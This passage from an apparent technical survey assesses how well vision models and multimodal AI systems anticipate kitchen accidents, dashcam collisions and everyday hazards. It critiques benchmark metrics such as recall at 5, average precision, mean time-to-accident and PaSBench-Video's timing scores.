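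Either way, accuracy falls quickly as the gap grows. The best of these models include the right pair among their five guesses only 19% to 29% of the time at gaps of two to four seconds, which is roughly what the caregiver in the crib example needed. Forecasts of specific actions are therefore better suited to triggering a spoken alert to the wearer or an automatic stop than to summoning someone from another room.

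### The 2026 challenge results

The top two entries in the 2026 EPIC-KITCHENS-100 challenge both used V-JEPA 2.1 (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026), which was released in March as a successor to V-JEPA 2. Both teams kept its encoder and predictor frozen, trained probes on top, and combined the scores of probes saved at different points in training. JFAA won with 27.95% on the hidden test set, followed by Wang and Xu's TAP-JEPA with 27.91%. The third entry scored 25.05%.

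These scores aren't directly comparable with V-JEPA 2's higher 39.7%, which comes from the validation set, whose labels are public. JFAA's best single checkpoint scored 39.6% on that set, nearly 12 points above its official result. Wizwand's *Action Anticipation on EK100 (val)*, a page that collects published scores, lists V-JEPA 2.1 itself at 40.8%, also on validation data. Most of the challenge entries' performance may therefore come from the frozen model.

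Chu and colleagues don't explain the drop. Unfamiliar people and kitchens seem an unlikely cause, because JFAA scored 30.90% on participants absent from the training data, higher than its overall score. It scored lower on rare actions, with 21.65% on the "tail" classes, the smallest classes that together make up 20% of the training data. That is the first figure to check when choosing a model for safety, and test scores are comparable only with other test scores.

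The two reports also show why a single score is a poor measure of danger. In one validation clip, JFAA predicted "wash plate", but the wearer then washed a cloth. In another, TAP-JEPA predicted "take onion" when the wearer was about to cut it. Recall at 5 doesn't count failing to predict the knife cut as more serious than failing to predict the cloth washing.

### Can one frame and a written record replace video?

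Pasca (2024), in *Summarize the Past to Predict the Future*, combined the last frame of a video with a written summary of past actions to forecast how people would handle objects. Benavent-Lledo, Bacharidis and colleagues (2025), in *Action Anticipation at a Glimpse*, asked whether a single frame and a record of past actions can replace video. To forecast the action one second ahead, their system, AAG, uses one frame, an estimate of how far each part of the scene is from the camera, and the names of the last three to seven actions.

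The researchers tested AAG on videos of people assembling things, not on EPIC-KITCHENS-100. IKEA-ASM shows people assembling furniture and Assembly101 shows them assembling toy vehicles. The tests used third-person video from both. Meccano shows people assembling a toy motorbike, filmed with a head-mounted camera. The researchers also built a version of AAG that takes 16 frames, for a fair comparison. In the table, a "predicted" record comes from a model that recognises actions in earlier frames, and a "true" record comes from human labels. The scores are first-guess accuracy for IKEA-ASM and Meccano, and mean-class recall at 5 for Assembly101.

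| What the model receives | IKEA-ASM | Meccano | Assembly101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One frame, no record | 38.8% | 27.2% | 6.2% |
| One frame and predicted record | 44.7% | 26.4% | 8.9% |
| 16 frames and predicted record | 46.0% | 27.2% | 11.2% |
| One frame and true record | 61.8% | 31.9% | 24.9% |
| 16 frames and true record | 63.2% | 33.9% | 33.1% |
| True record, no images | 63.6% | 31.8% | 38.5% |

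When the record of completed steps is predicted, replacing one frame with 16 adds only 0.8 to 2.3 points, while correcting the record adds 5 to 17 points. On IKEA-ASM and Assembly101, forecasts made with the correct record are better without images than with them. Earlier events therefore matter a great deal in these tasks, but most of the useful information is in the record, not in the movement just before the forecast. The case of the electrician who may or may not have switched off the power is similar, because the danger depends on whether an earlier step was completed.

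The phrase "single frame" is slightly misleading here, because a camera must have watched the earlier steps to produce a record of them. That record also has to be accurate to be useful. The recogniser named 67% of actions correctly on IKEA-ASM but only 31% on Meccano, where its errors made forecasts slightly worse than having no record.

It is hard to infer past actions from a single frame. Benavent-Lledo and colleagues asked three multimodal models to do this with a frame from IKEA-ASM. Forecasts that used the models' guesses were right 37.5% to 38.7% of the time, no better than forecasts made without any record of past actions. Those models were fairly small, but in a follow-up, *Understanding Multimodal Complementarity for Single-Frame Action Anticipation* (Benavent-Lledo, Bacharidis and colleagues, 2026), the team also tried GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 and still chose the recogniser.

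The follow-up system, AAG+, picks a sharp frame from the last few and trains on records with deliberate errors so that it learns to tolerate them. It scores close to VLMAH, which uses eight frames and a record, on IKEA-ASM (51.3% against 52.3%) and Meccano (27.2% against 29.1%). On Assembly101, a version of AAG+ that forecasts from the record without the current image scores 13.0%, against 25.1% for VLMAH.

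Benavent-Lledo and colleagues conclude that one frame can be enough for structured tasks, while video still helps with flexible ones. That seems right for furniture assembly. Assembly101 may be a better guide to kitchens, because its participants worked without fixed instructions and cooks often do things in their own order. The practical lesson for someone building a monitor is to keep a running log of completed steps and check its accuracy before adding more frames. The written summaries in PaSBench-Video are a simple version of such a log.

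### From the next action to the chance of harm

A forecast of the next action is not yet a forecast of harm. To get from one to the other, a system needs to know how dangerous each possible action would be in the current situation:

P(harm) = Σ P(action | video) × P(harm | action, state)

The sum runs over every possible next action. The state includes whatever affects the danger, such as whether the oil in a pan is hot.

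Suppose a cook holding a jug of water is standing next to a pan of very hot oil. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Next action | Probability | Chance of harm if it happens | Contribution to risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| take plate | 35% | 0.1% | 0.035% |
| take spoon | 25% | 0.1% | 0.025% |
| turn off hob | 15% | 0 | 0 |
| open drawer | 12% | 0 | 0 |
| put potato in pan | 8% | 1% | 0.080% |
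| pour water into pan | 3% | 60% | 1.800% |
| anything else | 2% | 0.1% | 0.002% |
| Total | 100% | | 1.942% |

Pouring the water accounts for 93% of the risk, but it is the sixth most likely action, so a top-five list omits it. The five listed actions carry a total risk of 0.14%, about one-fourteenth of the true figure. If preventing a burn is worth about 100 needless warnings, the system should warn whenever the risk exceeds roughly 1%. It would therefore warn if it used the full list, but not if it used only the top five. A model could have excellent recall at 5 and still miss the action that carries most of the risk.

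The state can change the answer just as much. Pouring water into a cold pan is harmless. If the model considers hot and cold oil equally likely, the total risk falls to about 1%, right at the threshold. An earlier frame that shows the cook turning on the hob would settle whether the oil is hot.

Using the formula with current models takes extra work. Challenge entries provide a longer list, with 100 pairs for each clip, but the scores in JFAA and TAP-JEPA come from classifiers that rate each action separately, so they don't have to add up to one or match real frequencies. Recall at 5 depends only on their ranking. A developer would have to calibrate the scores, for example by checking that actions with a score of 3% follow about 3% of the time, which is difficult for rare actions.

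A classifier can't predict an action that is missing from its training labels. The labels in EPIC-KITCHENS-100 come from normal cooking, so they leave out some accidents. Forecasting the wearer's actions also doesn't cover accidents such as a slip on a wet floor, or a pan that catches fire while the cook does nothing.

### VLESA: judging an action against its goal

*VLESA* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that forecasts a person's next actions and then judges whether they are safe. A general-purpose multimodal model, Llama 4 Scout, receives up to eight frames from the video so far. It infers the camera wearer's goal and proposes one, three or five next actions, using a fixed vocabulary of 219 verbs and 407 objects. A smaller model, the safety filter, then receives the current frame, the inferred goal and one proposed action, and labels the action "safe" or "unsafe". The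 goal matters because picking up a knife is normal when someone is making dinner but alarming when they seem to be threatening another person.

Because unsafe footage is scarce, the team made unsafe training examples by editing text. Each safe example paired a frame from Ego4D with the action the wearer actually performed. Llama 4 Scout changed that action slightly so that it broke one of 32 written safety rules, while the frame and the goal stayed the same. The team used the resulting dataset, EgoSafety, to fine-tune the filter, a two-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL. The filter wrote four answers for each example, and training made the correct ones more likely.

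On held-out EgoSafety examples, the trained filter caught 89.4% of unsafe actions and accepted 90.2% of safe ones. Llama 4 Scout, prompted to do the same job without this training, caught 35.1% of unsafe actions and accepted 95.0% of safe ones. The test may be too easy, because people performed all the safe actions and a language model invented all the unsafe ones. The filter may have partly learned to spot invented actions.

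The team then tested the whole system on 189 of the generated clips in ASIMOV-2.0. They counted how often it raised an alarm within half a second of the moment human raters had marked.

| Proposed actions | Trained filter, exact frame | Trained filter, within 0.5 s | Prompted filter, exact frame | Prompted filter, within 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.8% | 72.0% | 16.4% | 40.2% |
| 3 | 67.2% | 95.8% | 28.0% | 56.1% |
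| 5 | 70.4% | 98.9% | 30.7% | 70.9% |

The 98.9% is less impressive than it looks, because a monitor that always warned would score 100%. Every clip becomes unsafe, and the measure, as Hu and colleagues describe it, doesn't penalize alarms at other times. A single unsafe proposal was also enough to trigger an alarm in these tests, so more proposals could only raise the score.

The wider window also gives the system more chances to trigger an alarm, because it contains three frames at two frames per second. If each frame independently had a 67.2% chance of triggering an alarm, at least one would do so 96.5% of the time, close to the reported 95.8%. The high score therefore doesn't show that the alarms cluster around the right moment. The paper also reports better results than leading multimodal models, but those models had the harder task of naming when to intervene.

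The filter rejects 9.8% of safe actions, so false alarms could be a serious problem. If it checked one safe action every half second and its errors were independent, it would raise about 12 false alarms a minute. With five safe proposals per check, 40% of checks would produce at least one false alarm. Errors on neighbouring frames are probably similar, so in practice false alarms would come in bunches, but a rate close to 12 a minute would still make the device unusable.

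The paper's description of the method gives a different rule, in which the system raises an alarm only if every proposed action is unsafe. This would reduce false alarms but miss the cook with the jug, who has several safe options. Neither rule accounts for how likely each action is. The formula above does, and a system could apply it by combining calibrated forecasts with a filter that estimates the probability of harm instead of giving a yes or no.

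VLESA uses earlier frames to help infer the goal and propose actions, but its filter receives only a single frame. In the electrician's case, the filter can't determine whether the power is off unless that frame or the wording of the goal reveals it. Adding a log of completed steps to the filter's input would be a fairly simple fix, and the assembly results suggest it could help if the log were accurate.

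Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong goal leads to wrong safety judgments, that the system misses hazards caused by actions it never proposes, and that it is too slow for fast-changing situations. They have not yet tested it on real first-person video of people in danger.

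## Training a dedicated model to predict collisions

Most research on car crashes trains a model to estimate the chance of an accident directly from dashcam video, without first forecasting specific actions as VLESA does. These dedicated models are small and fast, but the scores that researchers usually report can overstate how well the models anticipate accidents.

### One risk score per frame

Liu, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Predict and Resist*, set out the standard formulation. At each frame t, the model f turns the footage so far into a probability of an accident:

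p(t) = f(V₁, …, Vₜ)

The system warns at the first frame where p(t) reaches a threshold. If that happens at frame t₀ and the accident starts at frame τ, the lead time is τ − t₀ frames. Suppose a camera records 20 frames per second, a crash starts at frame 90, and p(t) first reaches a threshold of 0.5 at frame 60. The lead time is 30 frames, or 1.5 seconds. With a threshold of 0.3, the same model might warn at frame 40, one second earlier, but it would also warn on more drives where nothing happens.

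The formula allows the model to use every earlier frame, but a model that used only the latest frame would also fit it.

### The first recurrent models

Chan and colleagues built their 2016 model, DSA, around a recurrent network, which carries a memory from each frame to the next. *STAGNet* (Vipulananthan, Mohottala and colleagues, 2025) describes how DSA works. A detector finds the road users in each frame, and an attention mechanism gives more weight to those that seem important. The network also receives features of the whole frame and of movement across five consecutive frames.

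Training needs a target for every frame. Researchers usually labelled all frames of an accident clip as positive, including those from seconds before anything went wrong, and made mistakes on the early frames count less. Patera, Chen and Fang (2026), in *Lightweight Spatio-Temporal Modeling via Temporally Shifted Distillation for Real-Time Accident Anticipation*, still use a loss of this kind. For an accident clip it is

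loss = − Σ e^(−max(0, (τ − t)/r)) × log p(t)

where r is the frame rate, so (τ − t)/r is the number of seconds left. The weight is 1 at the crash, 0.37 one second before it, 0.14 at two seconds and 0.01 at 4.5 seconds. The same low score therefore costs 90 times as much at the crash as it does 4.5 seconds earlier. In a normal clip, every frame has full weight, and the loss rises with the score.

The loss penalises late misses more than early ones, which makes sense because early frames contain less evidence. But it still rewards a high score at the start of an accident clip, when there may be no visible sign of the crash. Without such a sign, a model can predict the crash only by learning which kinds of scene tend to come before one, such as a crowded junction at night.

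### Average precision and mean time-to-accident

Researchers judge these models by two numbers. Average precision measures how well the scores separate accident clips from normal ones. Precision is the share of warnings that are correct, and recall is the share of accidents that get a warning. Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision. Average precision is the area under the curve that plots one against the other:

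AP = ∫ P(R) dR

For example, four clips might have top scores of 0.9 (accident), 0.8 (normal), 0.6 (accident) and 0.3 (normal). To catch only the accident scored 0.9, the system gives one warning, which is correct, so precision is 100%. To catch both accidents, it gives three warnings, two of them correct, so precision is 67%. Average precision is the mean of these two values, about 83%.

A model that can't tell which clips contain an accident gets a score roughly equal to the share of clips that do. This share is the baseline for any reported score, and it varies by dataset.

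Mean time-to-accident is the average lead time over the accidents the model catches, averaged again over all thresholds. It excludes normal clips, so false alarms don't lower it.

A model that warns all the time would be useless in a car, but it can still score very well on lead time. *Domain-Enhanced Dual-Branch Model for Efficient and Interpretable Accident Anticipation* (Guan, Liao and colleagues, 2025) reports that each accident in the DAD dataset starts at frame 90, at 20 frames per second, and that the test set has 165 accident clips and 301 normal ones. A model that always warns would therefore get a lead time of 4.5 seconds on every accident, with an average precision of 35.4% (165/466).

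### What current models do with time

STAGNet builds a graph of the road users in each frame, with stronger links between objects that are closer together. It also links each object to objects of the same type in the previous frame, most strongly to those that look similar. A video network called SlowFast also processes the current and preceding frames as a whole, and a recurrent network carries its output forward. A second graph connects each frame to the 20 before it, and the final layers produce the risk score.

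Vipulananthan and colleagues tested what the video features contribute by replacing SlowFast with VGG-16, which processes one image at a time. Average precision fell from 92.7% to 80.9% on DoTA and from 95.4% to 81.9% on DADA-2000. This suggests that features computed across frames help, but the experiment didn't test prediction from a single frame, because the graphs and the recurrent network still linked the frames.

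*VAGNet* (Vipulananthan and Chitraranjan, 2026), the same laboratory's next model, drops the object detector, which was the slowest step. It uses VideoMAE-V2, a large video model trained to fill in hidden parts of clips, to turn the current frame and the 15 before it, about 1.5 seconds of video, into one list of features. A transformer and a graph then relate these features over time. On DAD, VAGNet scores 78.0% with VideoMAE-V2, 62.9% with SlowFast and 54.8% with VGG-16. Part of VideoMAE-V2's advantage may come from its larger and more varied training data rather than its use of motion.

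Zhou (2026), in *Investigating Spatiotemporal Redundancy in Video Transformer for Collision Anticipation*, examined what VideoMAE-V2 represents after training on Nexar clips. Simple classifiers could tell whether objects were approaching or retreating, most easily using the middle layers, so the model contains information about motion. The difference between collision and normal clips became clearest in layers near the end of the network. Zhou also merged similar tokens from neighbouring moments, which halved the computation and lowered average precision only from 74.8% to 74.4%. Motion could still matter despite this small drop, because the merging takes place inside the network, after earlier layers have combined information from different frames.

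#### Shrinking the model

Patera and colleagues designed their model for small computers in vehicles. They used distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to reproduce the features of a "teacher". The teacher, MobileCLIP, handles only still images. The student receives frames up to time t and must match the teacher's features for the next frame, so it has to learn how scenes change. The researchers also hid 30% of the student's visual tokens during this stage, which forced it to rely on its memory. In addition, they trained it to match clips with written accident descriptions.

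The student has 26 million parameters and scores 75.3% on DAD. Replacing its memory across frames with a version that works only within each frame lowered the score to 55.6%. Having it predict three frames ahead instead of one lowered the score from 75.3% to 70.7%.

The model runs at 80 frames per second on an NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano, a small embedded computer, but a warning might still come 0.9 seconds after a cue appears. The model processes 32 frames at once, which takes 0.4 seconds. Each batch shares half its frames with the previous one, so with a camera that supplies 30 frames per second, a new cue could wait another half-second for its batch to fill.

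#### Predicting when the accident will happen

Zhao, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Accident Anticipation via Temporal Occurrence Prediction*, object to labelling every frame of an accident clip as positive, because risk changes from moment to moment. People can mark the time of a crash more precisely than the risk in each frame. Their model receives five frames, covering half a second, and produces 20 scores, one for an accident at each 0.1-second step over the next two seconds. If the crash is 0.8 seconds away, the target is 1 for the eighth score and 0 for the rest. If it is more than two seconds away, every target is 0, so training no longer rewards high scores on uneventful frames. The system warns when any of the 20 scores passes the threshold.

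The new targets helped only when the model processed the five frames together. They raised recall at 0.5 to 1.0 seconds before the crash from 56% to 67% with an encoder that did this, but lowered it from 39% to 34% with one that processed each frame separately.

The researchers also limited how many false alarms the model could raise. The table shows average recall on CAP, the larger part of MM-AU, for half-second video segments at different times before the crash.

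| Time before the crash | No limit on false alarms | False alarm rate up to 10% | False alarm rate up to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–1.0 s | 93.9% | 67.5% | 33.7% |
| 1.0–1.5 s | 83.8% | 39.8% | 8.8% |
| 1.5–2.0 s | 71.6% | 21.4% | 2.3% |

The last column comes closest to what a usable device would need, since the team considers more than one false alarm a minute unacceptable. A minute contains 120 half-second pieces, so a 10% false alarm rate would mean about 12 false alarms a minute and a 1% rate about 1.2, if errors were independent. At the 1% limit, the model catches about a third of crashes in the last second before impact and very few earlier. These figures are averages over all rates up to the limit, so recall at exactly 1% would be somewhat higher. Even so, the results are far weaker than the first column suggests.

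### Reported scores against the floor

The table compares published results on DAD with those of a model that always warns. DSTA, an attention-based model from 2022, appears twice because researchers have reported its results in two ways.

| Model | Average precision | Points above the floor | Mean time-to-accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always warn | 35.4% | 0 | 4.50 s |
| DSA | 48.1% | 12.7 | 1.34 s |
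| DSTA, long lead time | 56.1% | 20.7 | 3.66 s |
| DSTA, best average precision | 72.3% | 36.9 | 1.50 s |
| STAGNet | 64.4% | 29.0 | 4.54 s |
| Patera and colleagues, without distillation or pre-training | 39.4% | 4.0 | 3.97 s |
| Patera and colleagues, full model | 75.3% | 39.9 | 4.04 s |
| VAGNet | 78.0% | 42.6 | 4.41 s |
| Guan and colleagues | 87.7% | 52.3 | 4.47 s |
| *Predict and Resist* | 91.2% | 55.8 | 4.59 s |

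Average precision has clearly improved since 2016, but lead times are much weaker evidence of progress. Without distillation or pre-training, Patera and colleagues' model has an average precision barely above the floor, yet its lead time is only 0.07 seconds shorter than the full model's. In DSTA's two rows, the version with 16 points more average precision has more than two seconds less lead time. A paper that took average precision from one row and lead time from the other would combine results that no single version achieved.

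Two of the lead times are longer than 4.5 seconds, which is impossible if lead time is measured back from frame 90. Those papers must measure from a different point or contain an error. The *VAGNet* paper, which shares authors with *STAGNet*, gives STAGNet's lead time as 4.32 seconds instead of 4.54.

Guan and colleagues report an average warning time of 4.47 seconds, which is possible but hard to believe as anticipation. The average warning would come 0.03 seconds into the clip, when the model has received a single frame and has not yet seen anything move. If it really separates accident clips from normal ones that early, it must be using the look of the scene or some other difference between the clips.

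That paper also reports that replacing a fixed threshold with one learned in training raised average precision from 61.2% to 87.7%. This needs explaining, because average precision depends only on how the clips are ranked, and subtracting the same threshold from every score leaves the ranking unchanged. Any real gain must come from an indirect effect on training.

Longer clips allow even less plausible lead times. Goldshmidt and colleagues tested DSTA on Nexar, where half the clips contain a collision or near miss, so random guessing would score about 50%. DSTA scored 53%, with a mean lead time of 9.8 seconds. Ten people trained in defensive driving judged 726 collisions and typically called for action 1.7 seconds before impact. DSTA's early warnings on Nexar are almost certainly false alarms that happened to come before a crash.

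Better models also warn too early, though to a lesser degree. VAGNet scores 81.3% on Nexar with a lead time of 4.69 seconds, but the human judges called for action more than 3.5 seconds ahead in only about 5% of collisions. Goldshmidt and colleagues trained versions of their model, BADAS, to treat only the last 1.0, 1.5 or 2.0 seconds before a collision as dangerous. The lead times were 3.1, 3.9 and 4.6 seconds respectively, so even these versions often warned well before that period.

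There are two good remedies. One, used by Zhao, Zou and colleagues, is to count any alarm before the labelled onset as false. On CAP this limits the average lead time to 1.86 seconds, and their model reaches 0.86 seconds. The other is to fix the lead time and measure only accuracy. *Observe Before You Alert* (2026) notes that Nexar's evaluation does this by calculating average precision at set intervals before the event, so a model gains nothing by warning earlier.

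High average precision can also be misleading. On CCD, even DSA scores about 99%. Vipulananthan and Chitraranjan explain that CCD's accident clips are mostly low-quality YouTube videos, while the normal clips are sharp footage from another collection, so a model can separate them by picture quality.

### General-purpose models on dashcam clips

Avena, Couto and Costa, in *Reading Risk*, tested how far a general model gets on DAD with no training on crashes. They used a version of MobileCLIP, the model family that supplied Patera and colleagues' teacher. MobileCLIP measures how well an image matches a written description. The researchers wrote descriptions of accidents, low-risk situations and safe driving, and converted the match scores s into probabilities:

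p(i) = e^(s(i)/T) / Σ e^(s(j)/T)

Here i indexes the descriptions, the sum runs over all of them, and T controls how strongly the best match dominates. A frame's risk score is the total probability of the accident descriptions.

Scoring each frame separately gave an average precision of 48.6%, slightly above DSA's 48.1% and 13 points above the floor. Three ways of averaging over recent frames gave 49.7% to 50.9%, with lead times of 2.3 to 2.5 seconds. Averaging smooths flicker but cannot measure how fast a gap is closing, so nearly all of this performance comes from how the scenes look. A single frame therefore contains some useful information about risk on DAD, though the best trained models do much better.

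MobileCLIP returns match scores, not text, so it is a limited stand-in for the multimodal models that might run a warning system. *Dashcam-Based Collision Anticipation (DCA) Using Multimodal Large Language Models* (Merakanapalli, 2026) compared six such models on 1,960 dashcam clips. The three commercial models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, clearly beat the three open ones and two simpler image-and-text models. GPT-4o was the most accurate. All six are now old, and the study measured accuracy, precision, recall and F1, none of which shows how early a model warned of a collision.

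### What a dedicated model gains and loses

Speed is the clearest advantage. VAGNet processes 38 frames per second on a modest graphics card, an NVIDIA Tesla T4, compared with 21 for STAGNet. The amount of computation it needs doesn't rise with the number of cars in view, which matters in dense traffic. A model that runs inside the vehicle also needs no network connection.

A numerical score also lets a developer run the model on ordinary drives, count the false alarms at each threshold, and choose the lowest threshold that keeps them tolerable. This isn't possible with a multimodal model that answers only yes or no. But the threshold needs rechecking after any change to the model. When Zhou removed parts of the network to make it faster, the scores shifted before the ranking of clips got much worse, so an old threshold could produce too many warnings or too few.

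The main drawback is that performance drops on unfamiliar footage, even from another dashcam dataset. When Vipulananthan and colleagues trained and tested STAGNet on DADA-2000, its average precision was 95.4%, but it fell to 67.5% when they trained it on DoTA instead. This cut its margin over the 40.8% floor by about half. Its lead time still rose slightly, from 3.1 to 3.3 seconds, which is another reason to distrust that measure. When they trained it on DADA-2000 and tested it on DoTA, average precision fell from 92.7% to 80.2%, with a floor of 50%. The researchers attribute the drops to differences in video compression, which would mean that the model had learned details of the recording as well as of the traffic.

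BADAS-Open, the public version of Goldshmidt and colleagues' model, seems at first to transfer better. It is V-JEPA 2 trained further on Nexar's 1,500 public videos. The table includes AUC, the chance that the model scores a random accident clip higher than a random normal one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, whatever share of the clips show accidents.

| Test set | Floor for average precision | DSTA | BADAS-Open | BADAS-Open's AUC |
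|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nexar | 50% | 53% | 86% | 0.88 |
| DADA-2000 | 66% | 74% | 87% | 0.77 |
| DoTA | 89% | 92% | 94% | 0.70 |

The 94% on DoTA is the weakest result, though it looks like the best, because the floor there is already 89%. AUC is clearly lower outside Nexar, although Goldshmidt and colleagues describe the performance as consistent across datasets. More data helped, and a commercial version trained on 40,000 videos reached an AUC of 0.87 on DADA-2000, though only 0.72 on DoTA.

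Changes in camera or setting can also cause errors. Patera and colleagues show two false alarms on footage from helmet-mounted cameras, one in a tightly packed group of motorbikes and one on a fast ride at night. Zhou aims to protect construction workers from machinery, but the experiments use only dashcam footage, so the results may not carry over to a building site. None of these models has training that would help it anticipate an accident involving an infant on a crib rail.

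A dedicated model also doesn't explain its warnings. Heatmaps can show which parts of the image raised the score, and VAGNet's tend to highlight nearby vehicles, but they don't show what those vehicles are about to do. *Beyond the Beep* (2026), which presents the second version of BADAS, adds heatmaps and a language model trained on frames that the collision model selects.

Guan and colleagues similarly combine the two kinds of model, with a dedicated predictor in the car and GPT-4o in the cloud. In their check, GPT-4o failed to judge the danger from the current frame alone. It gave correct alerts when it also received the predictor's result, and useful advice when the prompt included common causes of accidents. Their 73-word sample warning would take about half a minute to speak. A driver with 1.7 seconds to react needs a beep instead, but the text could help someone review the alarm afterwards.

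## Scoring a multimodal model's warnings on live video

A general-purpose model gives its warnings in words, so a test can check whether it identified the right danger as well as whether it warned in time. The first large test of unprompted warnings used still images and text. Its successor uses video and also measures false alarms.

### PaSBench: still images and written logs

*Towards Evaluating Proactive Risk Awareness of Multimodal Language Models* (Yuan, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) introduces PaSBench, a set of 416 scenarios that stop before any accident. The scenarios are based on 288 pieces of safety knowledge, such as the danger of eating wild mushrooms. Of the 416, 128 consist of one to four generated images, and the other 288 are written logs of what a person did, where and when. The model is prompted to act as a reminder assistant, but no user asks about danger.

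The team tested 36 models and ran each one 16 times per scenario. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the best, identified the risk in 71% of runs on images and 64% on text. The paper also reports that Gemini missed 45% of image risks and 55% of text risks in repeated trials, but it counts a risk as missed if at least one of the 16 runs failed.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors were concentrated in certain scenarios. It got all 16 runs right in 55% of the image scenarios, and in the rest it was right only about 36% of the time. If every scenario had been equally hard and the runs independent, a model with its overall accuracy of 71% would have got all 16 runs right in fewer than 1% of scenarios.

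Missing knowledge explains few of these failures. When the researchers presented the safety facts as true-or-false statements, every model they checked scored above 80%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87%. They also took the text-log runs that Gemini 2.5 Pro had failed, gave the model the relevant fact, and asked whether anyone in the log was ignoring it. It then found the problem in 74% of cases. But every log contained a violation, so the test doesn't measure how often the model would wrongly report one in a safe log.

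Repeated attempts help even weak models. GPT-4.1-nano was right in only about 30% of runs on images, but over 32 runs it identified 87.5% of the risks at least once. A video monitor that decides several times a second gets many chances to catch a risk, but also many chances to raise a false alarm. PaSBench can't measure false alarms because it has no safe scenarios.

### How PaSBench-Video runs a clip

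PaSBench-Video, which shares several authors with PaSBench, adds safe footage and precise timing. Zhao and colleagues tested 13 models on 481 risky clips and 259 safe ones. Each model makes its first decision half a second into a clip and another every 0.3 seconds. For each decision, it receives only frames from the previous three seconds, up to 31 of them.

The prompt names the domain, such as driving, and tells the model to warn only if the frames already show a concrete risk that someone could act on. Normal traffic or people nearby are not enough. The model returns a yes or no, a risk level, a reason, a warning of at most 12 words, a recommended action and a confidence score.

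The model also updates a short written summary of the scene, including objects and movements, which it receives with the next window. The summary leaves out the model's earlier decisions to warn or stay silent.

The test continues after the first warning, until the accident or the end of a safe clip. A 40-second safe clip therefore requires 132 decisions.

The test times a warning by the latest frame the model had received, not by when its answer arrives, so the scores don't account for the time the model takes to answer.

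### Four metrics applied to one clip

Let r be the hazard onset, a the accident and τ the minimum lead time, which is one second in the main results. The four metrics run from loosest to strictest:

- **Any-Det** requires at least one warning by a − τ, however early.
- **Any-Hit** requires at least one warning between r and a − τ.
- **First-Hit** requires the first warning to fall between r and a − τ.
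- **First-Act** requires a First-Hit that also names the right source of danger.

In an invented kitchen clip, a toddler starts pulling a kettle's cord at 6 seconds, and the kettle falls at 12. A dog is asleep on the floor nearby. A warning is on time if it comes between 6 and 11 seconds. The table scores five possible sets of warnings.

| Warnings | Any-Det | Any-Hit | First-Hit | First-Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
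| 5.0 s, tripping over the dog | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| 5.0 s, dog; 8.0 s, falling kettle | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| 8.0 s, dog | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| 8.0 s, kettle | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 11.3 s, kettle | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |

In the second row, a parent who heard both warnings would have had four seconds to move the kettle, but the clip fails First-Hit because the first warning came a second too soon. First-Hit is this strict because a monitor that warned at every decision would pass Any-Det and Any-Hit on essentially every clip. It would pass First-Hit only on clips where the danger was already visible half a second in.

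For safe clips, the main measure is the share in which the model gives at least one warning.

### Results

No model scored above 20.0% on First-Act. The table shows six of the 13 models, with totals calculated from the published results for each domain.

| Model | Any-Det | Any-Hit | First-Hit | First-Act | Safe clips with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 31% | 20% | 83% |
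| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80% | 75% | 28% | 14% | 47% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35% | 33% | 19% | 14% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 52% | 39% | 22% | 12% | 53% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49% | 35% | 19% | 12% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17% | 16% | 11% | 3% | 12% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 93.6% on the loosest metric and 20.0% on the strictest. Most of the drop is between Any-Hit and First-Hit, so in about half of all risky clips it warned at a useful time but had already warned too early. Its first warning came before the hazard onset in 90% of driving clips, compared with 72% for Claude Opus 4.7.

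Claude Opus 4.7 did much better on daily-life clips than on driving clips. Its first warning was on time in 41% of daily-life clips and 12% of driving clips. It warned at least once in 23% of safe home and surveillance clips and in 82% of ordinary drives. On those drives it averaged 38.9 warnings per clip, or a warning at about a third of all decisions.

Claude Opus 4.7 warned at roughly 17% of decisions across all the safe clips, and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 26%. On windows from the same clips, Vasileva later measured 16% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 7% for Gemini 4 Argon, though with a different protocol.

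#### Lead times

Even warnings that came after the hazard onset usually left little time. Zhao and colleagues looked at every clip in which the first warning fell between the onset and the accident, even if less than a second remained. The median lead time was 1.7 seconds, and 35% of the warnings came less than a second before the accident. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 had medians above three seconds.

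The researchers attribute those longer lead times to frequent alarms that happened to fall early in long hazards. This is plausible because a model that warns often is more likely to warn soon after a hazard begins, whether or not it has detected the hazard.

#### Wrong sources

On average, only 57% of a model's on-time first warnings named the right source. Zhao and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to sort the 504 failures into seven types.

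| Error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong object of the right kind | 36.9% | A bus on the left instead of a car leaving a parking space |
| Wrong kind of object | 33.9% | A pedestrian instead of a car running a red light |
| Camera or lighting conditions | 11.1% | Sun glare instead of a braking car |
| Right object, wrong danger | 8.1% | A fall from a ladder instead of a falling branch |
| Invented hazard | 3.8% | Flames near a grill during a hailstorm |
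| Too vague | 3.8% | "Possible medical distress" instead of choking |
| Wrong place or direction | 2.4% | A vehicle approaching from the right instead of the left |

Some of these warnings would still help, since a driver who brakes for an imaginary pedestrian may also avoid the car running the light. First-Hit is a reasonable measure for an alarm that only prompts someone to stop or look up, but First-Act matters more when the response depends on what the danger is. First-Act is also better evidence of understanding, although a model could still pass it by recognising a risky object in one frame.

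### Are the models reacting to surface activity?

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models react to how much is happening in a scene, without working out whether it will lead to harm. On this view, a more sensitive model simply has a lower alarm threshold. Driving is harder for the models than daily life because normal traffic looks like traffic before a crash, while a fall or an open flame looks unusual.

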